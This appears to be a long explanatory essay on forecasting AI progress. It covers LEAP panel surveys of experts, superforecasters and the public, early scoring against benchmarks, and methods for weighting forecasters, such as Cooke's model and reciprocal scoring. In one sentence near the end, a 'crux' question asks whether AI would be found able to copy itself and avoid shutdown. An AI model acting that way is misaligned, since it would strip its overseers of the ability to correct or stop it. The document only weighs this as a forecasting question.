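AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither organisation appears to have published interim results. One question is how quickly METR's measure of task length will double. From 2019 to 2025, the measure doubled a little less than twice a year. A Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, at one point showed a 53% chance of a doubling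 time under four months.

Cotra has already started to check her forecasts for 2026. On 14 January, she expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed half the time on programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. The best figure then was about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours. It may never be possible to score either forecast firmly, because METR has very few tasks that long and may struggle to create more.

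She forecast that the same three companies' revenue would reach $110 billion by December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Even $110 billion may be too low, because Epoch AI cites an estimate that the whole generative AI industry's annualized revenue was about $175 billion in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most of the market for leading models.

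Cotra also chose five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in mid-August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, AI was closest to writing a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but readers doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write such a paper.

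She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed is, alone, weaker evidence of faster progress. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and it had completed three or four by mid-August.

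## A running panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public roughly once a month, so it can show whether superforecasters forecast AI better or worse than experts, which AI Digest's survey can't. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue the panel through 2028. By then, a panelist who answers every survey could have scores on dozens of AI questions, which would be enough to start separating skill from luck.

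The 339 experts come from four fields. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 of them answered the second survey, held in August and September 2025: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The survey was also completed by 58 of the 60 superforecasters and 1,022 of the roughly 1,400 members of the public. Computer scientists were less than a quarter of the experts who answered, so LEAP's "median expert" is not a typical AI researcher. The mix of fields seems to matter little, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four fields' forecasts.

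Superforecasters put more work into their answers than experts did. They wrote more than 200 words in 23% of their explanations, compared with 8% for experts.

### How the groups differ

On most questions in the first three surveys, experts expected faster progress than the public did. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts gave AI a 32% chance of mattering at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press, and the public gave it 22%.

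The groups' forecasts still overlap considerably. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. That seems to mean the expert would expect faster progress in about 58 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if the two groups were identical.

Murphy and colleagues also checked whether careless answers explained the public's lower forecasts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress. Similarly, XPT participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. A good record on other questions doesn't seem to be associated with any particular view of AI. The public may still turn out to be less accurate on AI, since the Forecasting Research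 Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* reports that educated members of the public did far worse than both other groups on the XPT's questions overall.

Experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions in the early surveys, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, this pattern no longer held reliably. The table gives the median forecasts on five questions from later surveys.

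| Question | Survey closed | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres, end of 2030 | December 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | December 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
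| Year in which that length reaches eight hours | May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2050 (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) | June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters expected more than experts on the last three questions, including an earlier date for eight-hour tasks. The public expected the least on most of them but gave the earliest date for tiny companies worth $10 billion.

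### What changed in nine months

Superforecasters appear to have been moving toward experts' forecasts, based on the one question that LEAP has repeated so far. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would reach each level of a scale by 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. It puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

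The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters most often picked level 7 as the most likely in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

Because the same people answered twice, the rise can't be explained by a change in the mix of respondents, as it might be in the AI Impacts surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this design may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The answers were still noisy, since after the same nine months of news, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of them may simply have answered a hard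 question differently the second time.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defines it as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

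Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional chance rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. That is much later than the 2042 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' latest survey, even though HLMI also includes physical work and sounds harder. LEAP's broader panel and its requirement that the system be on sale may explain part of the difference. Differences in question wording could explain the rest, as they did in the AI Impacts surveys.

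### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

An average forecast conceals two kinds of doubt: each panelist is unsure, and panelists disagree with one another. LEAP can measure both because panelists usually give three quantiles. Statisticians split the total variance as follows:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

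Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. For example, a quarter of experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. A quarter also expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

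Such wide disagreement suggests that many individual ranges are too narrow. If the forecasts follow bell curves and the combined distribution of everyone's views is correct, the typical expert's 80% interval would contain the outcome only a little more than half the time. This is because an individual's own uncertainty makes up 49% of the combined variance, so their curve is only 70% as wide as the combined one, and its centre is usually in the wrong place. For planning around LEAP, the combined distribution is therefore a better guide than the range given by one well-regarded expert.

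The spread of experts' medians is also not a confidence interval. If half of all experts give medians between 60% and 90% for some benchmark, that range shows only how much their best guesses differ. It leaves out how unsure each expert is.

### The first results on capabilities

Enough time has passed to see whether the forecasts on a few capability questions were too low. In the fourth survey, in November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

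The benchmark's problems change over time, and later systems may score lower on newer sets. The 14% forecast will still be too low, because the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. But GPT-5.2 attempted a set of only 15 problems and solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 had added only two.

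Each of the 15 problems is worth nearly 7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14% means solving about two. A system that could solve 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any system, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Luck may have made the experts' error look larger than it was, though it is unlikely to explain a rise from one problem to five.

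The question about METR's measure of task length is still open. When the eighth survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that any AI system could complete 80% of the time was one that takes a person 1.5 hours. The three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is now the lowest possible answer. The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few panelists may have seen the result before answering.

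The public's median of 3 hours is therefore already too low. The experts' median will also be too low if any system beats the current best by more than 18 minutes by December, and the superforecasters' median will be if the gain is more than 24 minutes. All three forecasts were close to a simple trend line. If the 80% measure had grown at the long-run pace of METR's 50% measure, it would have risen from 1.5 hours in April to roughly 3.5 hours by the end of December.

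The medians are only half an hour apart, so this question will be of little use for judging which group forecasts best. The groups' median dates for eight-hour tasks should be far more informative, because they range from 2028 to 2037. If the measure kept doubling at its long-run pace from the May figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, before any of the three median dates.

On FrontierMath, the median expert expected a top score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of experts expected at least 90%, a figure that Murphy and colleagues link to Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark. In September 2026, the news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest set of problems. Tier 4 is separate from Tiers 1 to 3, so this score can't settle the forecast, but it is a strong hint because a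 system that good would be expected to pass 75% on the easier tiers. If it did, both medians were too low, and the public's was much further off.

The Millennium Prize question may also be decided early. The Next Web reports that OpenAI made a claim in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, the experts' median forecast of 60% would have a Brier score of 0.16. A forecast of 81% would score 0.04, and one of 30% would score 0.49.

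Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a question in the fifth survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on that benchmark. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Good Judgment objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about AI and argued that the full report was more nuanced than the summary. In July 2026, the institute reported that a system from the company Cassi had become the first to rank above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets. Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, the Arabic version of a newspaper column, put the best AI system's overall score at 68.8 by September, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters. If AI passes them in 2026, the median forecast will have been too late, though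 the human score dates from 2024.

Nearly all of these early results suggest that panelists expected too little progress, but early results are bound to lean that way. A record score can only rise, so we can learn that a forecast was too low years before its deadline, but we have to wait until the deadline to learn that one was too high. The results are also not independent because, as in the XPT, they depend on a few closely related AI systems.

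The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP's three groups. Judging by the medians alone, experts were slightly more accurate than the public on FrontierMath and on METR's measure. Experts and superforecasters were nearly tied on METR's measure, so the medians give almost no basis for ranking one above the other. The institute says it looks forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters on questions such as the coding benchmark, to see what they believe about other topics.

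### Investment, company values and use at work

The outcomes of LEAP's questions about money are not yet known. The largest of these questions is about hyperscale data centres, which each draw at least 100 megawatts. The world had 36 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Experts expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, superforecasters 86 and the public 83.

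These forecasts imply similar growth rates of about 17%, 16% and 15% a year, and the gap between experts and superforecasters is small enough to be chance. All three forecasts are near the middle of the IEA's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so it will be hard to show that the most accurate group knew more than someone who had looked up the projection. Panelists also forecast capacity for 2026 and 2027, so the first check should be possible next year.

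The fourth survey also asked about the value per employee of top AI companies, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, which would already exceed the forecast for 2030.

Panelists reached similar numbers for very different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without requiring more staff. A correct median forecast would not show which explanation was right.

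Experts expected annual private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, or about 12% growth a year. AI Digest's respondents had badly underestimated AI revenue in 2025 by assuming that growth would slow, and this forecast may involve the same assumption. However, investment is different from revenue, and the Our World in Data series that LEAP uses covers only certain private deals. It excludes much of the most important spending, including data centres, chip manufacturing and companies' own research, so the forecast could be right even if total spending on AI grew several times faster.

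A poor starting figure may have affected another forecast. LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours in late 2024, based on an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the original figure but little more than four times the new midpoint. If panelists made their forecasts by multiplying the starting figure, a better figure would have led to a much higher forecast, so any error may be due as much to the question as to their judgement.

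The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to remain about 7% of new recruits at the 15 largest technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Experts expected the share to be 7.8% by 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%. Some panelists thought AI would hold the share down, and others pointed to the wider economy.

### A share of panelists reported as a probability

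In LEAP's first survey, panelists read three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The rapid scenario comes nearest to what the heads of leading AI companies predict. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose it in 2030, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The November 2025 report wrongly described this figure, one of LEAP's most quoted results, as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

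These are different quantities, because a panelist has to consider both what will happen and how the others will judge it. The table shows three imaginary panelists who all give the same answer.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Panelists who choose "rapid" if it happens | Panelists who choose "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Panelist 2 | 20% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
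| Panelist 3 | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

For Panelist 1, the calculation is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 4% + 19% = 23%. An answer of 23% could therefore come from someone who puts the chance of rapid progress anywhere from 5% to 40%, though this range depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

Readers noticed the problem soon after the report appeared. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal fully explained the error, and the institute changed both the post and the report. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

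The correction made the description accurate, but some panelists had probably given the probability that the original report described instead of the one the question asked for. The question was more than three pages long, mostly because of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering it this way. Nobody knows how many others did, so the average is hard to interpret.

The institute asked about other panelists because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, also told titotal that the error had no large effect on the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. Asking each panelist separately for the chance of rapid progress would have avoided the confusion, though there would have been no way to score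 the answers. The AGI question in the eighth survey is clearer, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

Another reader objected that the "slow" scenario was not very slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and someone who doubted that such robots would exist by 2030 had no slower option. But the report describes this scenario as progress levelling off close to the present, and experts on average expected 28% of the panel to choose it.

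### Risks that depend on the pace of progress

The ninth survey, held in May and June 2026, used scenarios again, this time asking panelists to make forecasts assuming a given scenario had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely panelists thought an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

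| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute calls this a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

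Forecasts like these are especially hard to score. At most one of the two scenarios will occur, so at least half of the answers can never be checked against an outcome, and none can be if progress is moderate. To score the other half, someone must first decide whether progress was slow or rapid, the same judgement that caused the trouble in the first survey.

Data on the cybercrime questions will arrive much sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. These forecasts imply average growth of 14% and 22% a year, both below the roughly 27% a year from 2022 to 2025.

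The survey also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance by 2030, and experts gave 25% by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both models, so the question stayed open, and a panelist who had foreseen a government stepping in within weeks would have received no credit.

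## Whether short-run accuracy should decide whose long-range forecasts count

Anyone who has to act now on a forecast for 2050 or 2100 can't wait to see whether it is right. Governments could take any of three approaches, each of which has serious defenders: give more weight to people who have forecast well so far, give more weight to people who know the most about AI, or set both groups aside and extend past trends.

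### Weighting people by their track record

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want the top contributors to forecasting tournaments to have more influence in policy debates. The best argument for this is that a scored record is public evidence of good judgement, unlike a job title or a confident manner. They expect the most useful participants to be "short-range belief updaters" whose judgements help governments adjust policy in time, and they think tournaments would be worth running even if they improved foresight only one to five years ahead. They don't claim that superforecasters can predict events as far off as 2100. On this view, a good record qualifies someone to join a panel that keeps revising its forecasts, which is a more modest claim than saying we should trust that person's forecast for 2100 today.

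Critics reply that skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises this doubt about unprecedented events, and points out that superforecasters and experts in the XPT still disagreed about AI risk after months of discussion. Their disagreement is weak evidence that the skill doesn't carry over, because one group could have been right and failed to persuade the other.

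A more serious objection is that the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same range of views about 2100, giving the accurate ones more weight will barely change the combined forecast. Track records could still help us choose between superforecasters and experts as groups, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the XPT's resolved questions.

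### Weighting subject knowledge

In their 2022 review, technicalities and colleagues at the consultancy Arb suggested shifting attention from generalist forecasters to competent machine-learning researchers who are keen to forecast. A generalist who doesn't understand how AI systems improve with scale has little to rely on except past scores. The reviewers also thought AI researchers would be more open to forecasting projects that involved their own colleagues.

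They still planned to select the researchers by their forecasting results. They gave a 33% chance that becoming a top forecaster is not very hard and takes only expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly. If that is right, it may be easier to teach AI researchers to forecast than to teach superforecasters machine learning. The later XPT results on AI, where experts did better than superforecasters, fit this view.

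But knowing a subject doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies in which specialists answered test questions from their own fields. For fewer than a third of the specialists, the correct answers fell inside their stated ranges about as often as they had claimed. The XPT's experts were too optimistic about climate technology, and virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. AI researchers may be no better calibrated than these specialists.

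In a reply to the review, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment said the best results come from combining superforecasters and experts as much as possible. This is sensible, but when the two groups' forecasts are far apart, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Extrapolating trends

Epoch AI and METR measure trends in AI and extrapolate them. For example, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that such trends contain information about the future because they follow from the economics of hardware and from investors' financial bets.

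The XPT provides the best evidence for this approach, because neither individual participants nor their median forecast clearly beat simply extending current trends. Superforecasters and experts also both expected spending on AI training to grow far more slowly than Epoch expected, so choosing the better group would not have fixed this.

But forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which trend to use. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, week-long software projects would be within AI's reach in the late 2020s. At the faster recent pace, they would be within reach in late 2026 or early 2027. Trend lines also did well in the XPT partly because many of its questions were about things that change slowly.

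The larger difficulty is that a trend in computing power or test scores isn't a forecast of human-level AI or extinction. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to connect the two with a model called Biological Anchors, which estimated how much computing power would match the human brain and when AI developers could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, while later analyses with updated trends gave dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by factors of ten or more, and modest changes to the model's assumptions can move the date by decades. People who extrapolate trends over long periods therefore rely on expert judgement too, though they may state it more openly.

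### How strongly four AI results favour the experts

The XPT's four AI results allow a rough calculation of how much more to trust the experts. Experts gave a 21.4% chance to the MATH result and superforecasters gave 9.3%, so the result was 2.3 times as likely according to the experts' forecast. The ratio was 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

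2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 (before rounding)

Someone who had trusted both sets of forecasts equally would then be more than 98% confident in the experts'.

Multiplying the forecast probabilities of the four results gives a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. This assumes that learning one result would not have changed anyone's forecast of the others. It's hard to believe any superforecaster made that assumption, since anyone who had heard the MATH score in advance would surely have raised their MMLU forecast too.

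At the other extreme, a single surprise about language models explains all four results, so they count as one piece of evidence, with a ratio between about 2 and 4 depending on which result represents them. For example, if every possible future with Olympiad gold also included the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold. The experts put that chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally would end up between 68% and 79% confident in the experts' forecasts.

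This second calculation is much closer to the truth, because bigger models and better training raised scores on all three benchmarks at once. The Olympiad result is the most likely to be independent, since it came later and required long chains of reasoning. If we count the benchmarks as one surprise and the gold medal as a second, independent one, the ratio is about 11. But the systems that reached gold were also language models, so even 11 is probably too high.

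The same method also ranks people who give the same forecast for every question above the experts. If the results were independent, they would favour someone who said 50% to everything over the experts by 31 to 1, and someone who was certain that AI would pass every test by 500 to 1. Progress was faster than expected on all four questions, so the ratio is higher for anyone who expected more from AI, whether from insight or from enthusiasm. A fairer test would include AI questions on which progress was slower than the experts expected.

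Applying the ratio to forecasts for 2100 also assumes that whatever made the experts better on benchmarks is relevant to those forecasts. Suppose there is only an even chance that it is. If it isn't, the two groups deserve equal trust. A ratio of 3 would then justify 62.5% confidence in the experts' long-range forecasts, and a ratio of 65 about 74%. More short-run results of the same kind could never raise the figure above 75%.

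### Why real skill can produce a weak correlation

Researchers could also check whether the people who forecast world events well are the ones who forecast AI well. Luck makes this correlation look weaker than it is, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Unreliable scores make the observed correlation between two skills weaker than the true one, an effect psychologists call attenuation. A score's reliability is the correlation that researchers would expect between people's scores on two similar sets of questions. It runs from 0, for a score that is pure luck, to 1. Suppose the true correlation between general forecasting skill and skill at forecasting AI is 0.6. If the general score has a reliability of 0.7 and the AI score 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.6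 × √(0.7 × 0.2) = 0.22.

These reliabilities are realistic. In the second season of the second IARPA tournament, the correlations between people's scores on the two halves of the questions imply that a 55-question record has a reliability of 0.7 to 0.8. Data from both seasons imply a reliability of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 for a four-question record, and four is the number of AI results that stand out in the XPT.

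In this example, general skill matters a great deal for forecasting AI, even though a correlation of 0.22 could suggest otherwise. If the true correlation were that size, a study of the XPT's 89 superforecasters would fail to find a statistically significant result a little under half the time.

In principle, a researcher can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by 0.37, the square root in the example. But this magnifies the uncertainty. If 169 people produced an observed correlation of 0.05, the corrected figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Recruiting more people would narrow the range but wouldn't make the scores more reliable. Adding questions would do both. With 16 AI questions instead of four, the reliability would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the observed correlation from 0.22 to about 0.35, if the new questions didn't all depend on the same advance in AI.

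Attenuation doesn't explain every weak correlation, though. The XPT's near-zero correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100 are more informative, because people's stated beliefs are probably much more stable than their scores on four questions. If the beliefs had a reliability of 0.9 and the accuracy scores 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.48. With 169 people, the Forecasting Research Institute would almost certainly have detected a correlation that large.

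The formula also assumes that luck on one set of questions is unrelated to luck on the other. A general tendency to expect little change may have helped people's scores on geopolitics and hurt them on AI, which could hide a real link between the two skills or even make the correlation negative.

### Weighting experts by test questions

When long-range questions have no outcomes yet, researchers can test forecasters on other questions and use the results to judge their long-range forecasts. Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of doing this in the 1980s. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field to which the researchers know the answers. The researchers then give more weight to the experts who did better on the test questions.

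The score combines statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible an expert's results would be if the stated ranges were correct. For example, suppose only four of an expert's ten 90% ranges contain the true value. A calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts, so this expert gets almost no weight. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving enormous ones.

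It is less clear how much the weights improve on a plain average. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights. In 2008, Robert Clemen had questioned whether performance weights were better, though from a small sample of studies.

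Lin and Cheng (2009) ran a stricter test in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. They left out one question at a time, calculated the experts' weights from the other questions and checked the forecast for the missing one. Both Cooke's combination and the equally weighted one did significantly better than the best single expert. That is a reason for an official deciding whom to believe about AI not to rely on one forecaster, even the one with the best record.

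Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of combining forecasts with the simplest, an equal average of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' whole probability distributions and taking the median of the result reduced the error by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights. So half of the improvement came from using each expert's full range of uncertainty, which doesn't require judging who is best.

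Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions works only if that skill carries over to the real questions. That assumption is reasonable when an engineer answers both sets of questions about the same kind of bridge, but doubtful when the test questions are about next year's AI benchmarks and the real question is about 2100. If the test questions all depend on language models, the weights may also favour people who happened to expect rapid progress.

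### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring does not require waiting for an outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how closely their forecast matches the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to match its forecast is to look for the truth too.

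They consider three people who estimate pandemic deaths over the next century. All three could say zero and win the prize without doing any work. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will research the question seriously, and that anyone who does so will reach the same answer, the others have to do the research too.

To test this in practice, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants in June 2021 to predict outcomes such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of that month. They randomly assigned participants to compete for accuracy prizes, compete to match a panel of superforecasters, or enter a prize draw unrelated to accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters also competed for accuracy prizes. Lower scores in the table are better, and zero is the prize-draw group's average.

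| Group | Score for best guesses | Score for whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy prizes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring produced best guesses as accurate as those from ordinary accuracy prizes, and slightly worse ranges. But the questions resolved in less than four weeks, and the superforecasters were competing to be accurate. For a forecast about 2100, neither team would have an outcome to keep its forecasts close to the truth.

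The method is most vulnerable to errors that both teams share. The mathematical model behind it assumes that each forecaster's evidence is noisy but correct on average, and that different people's errors are independent. Forecasters want to be close to the truth, with weight α, and close to the others, with weight π, which depends on the prize. Under these assumptions, they do best by reporting honestly, because their own evidence is their best guide both to the truth and to what others will say.

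Now suppose that everyone's evidence is too low by an amount b. If nobody notices, the two teams agree with each other, collect their prizes and are all wrong by b. If one person does notice, the forecast that serves her best corrects only this much of the error:

correction = b × α / (α + π)

If matching the other forecasters counts nine times as much to a forecaster as being right, she will correct only a tenth of the error. A larger prize for matching makes her correct even less.

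Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters might adjust for a bias they expect in others, but argue that this makes little sense if everyone has a strong record. The XPT gives a reason to doubt that argument, because its superforecasters had strong records but gave the four AI results an average chance of less than 10%. Two teams of these superforecasters could have closely matched each other's forecasts and both been badly wrong.

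Private knowledge poses a similar problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team doesn't know. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. A large team may find an obscure article this way, but not an unreleased model's test scores, which nobody outside the company can look up.

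In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect US Covid deaths, and the teams largely agreed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander wrote that their ranking of the policies looked reasonable compared with the best scientific paper he knew. But even a perfect match wouldn't have impressed him much, he added, because the forecasters could have copied the same paper's results. If they had, the teams' agreement would be only as reliable as that paper.

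Reciprocal scoring could also penalise people for holding an unusual view. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They would have lost money under reciprocal scoring, even though misjudging other people's opinions is a different mistake from misjudging AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend caution until they prove useful, for instance by predicting outcomes that researchers can check.

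### Near-term questions that would change minds

Another approach is to look for short-run questions whose answers would change people's long-run forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest choosing groups of early warning signs that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. The XPT's AI benchmarks would make a poor group because they are too closely related to one another.

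*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find such questions. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the Effective Altruism community and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

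The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had received more attention since the release of GPT-4.

Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

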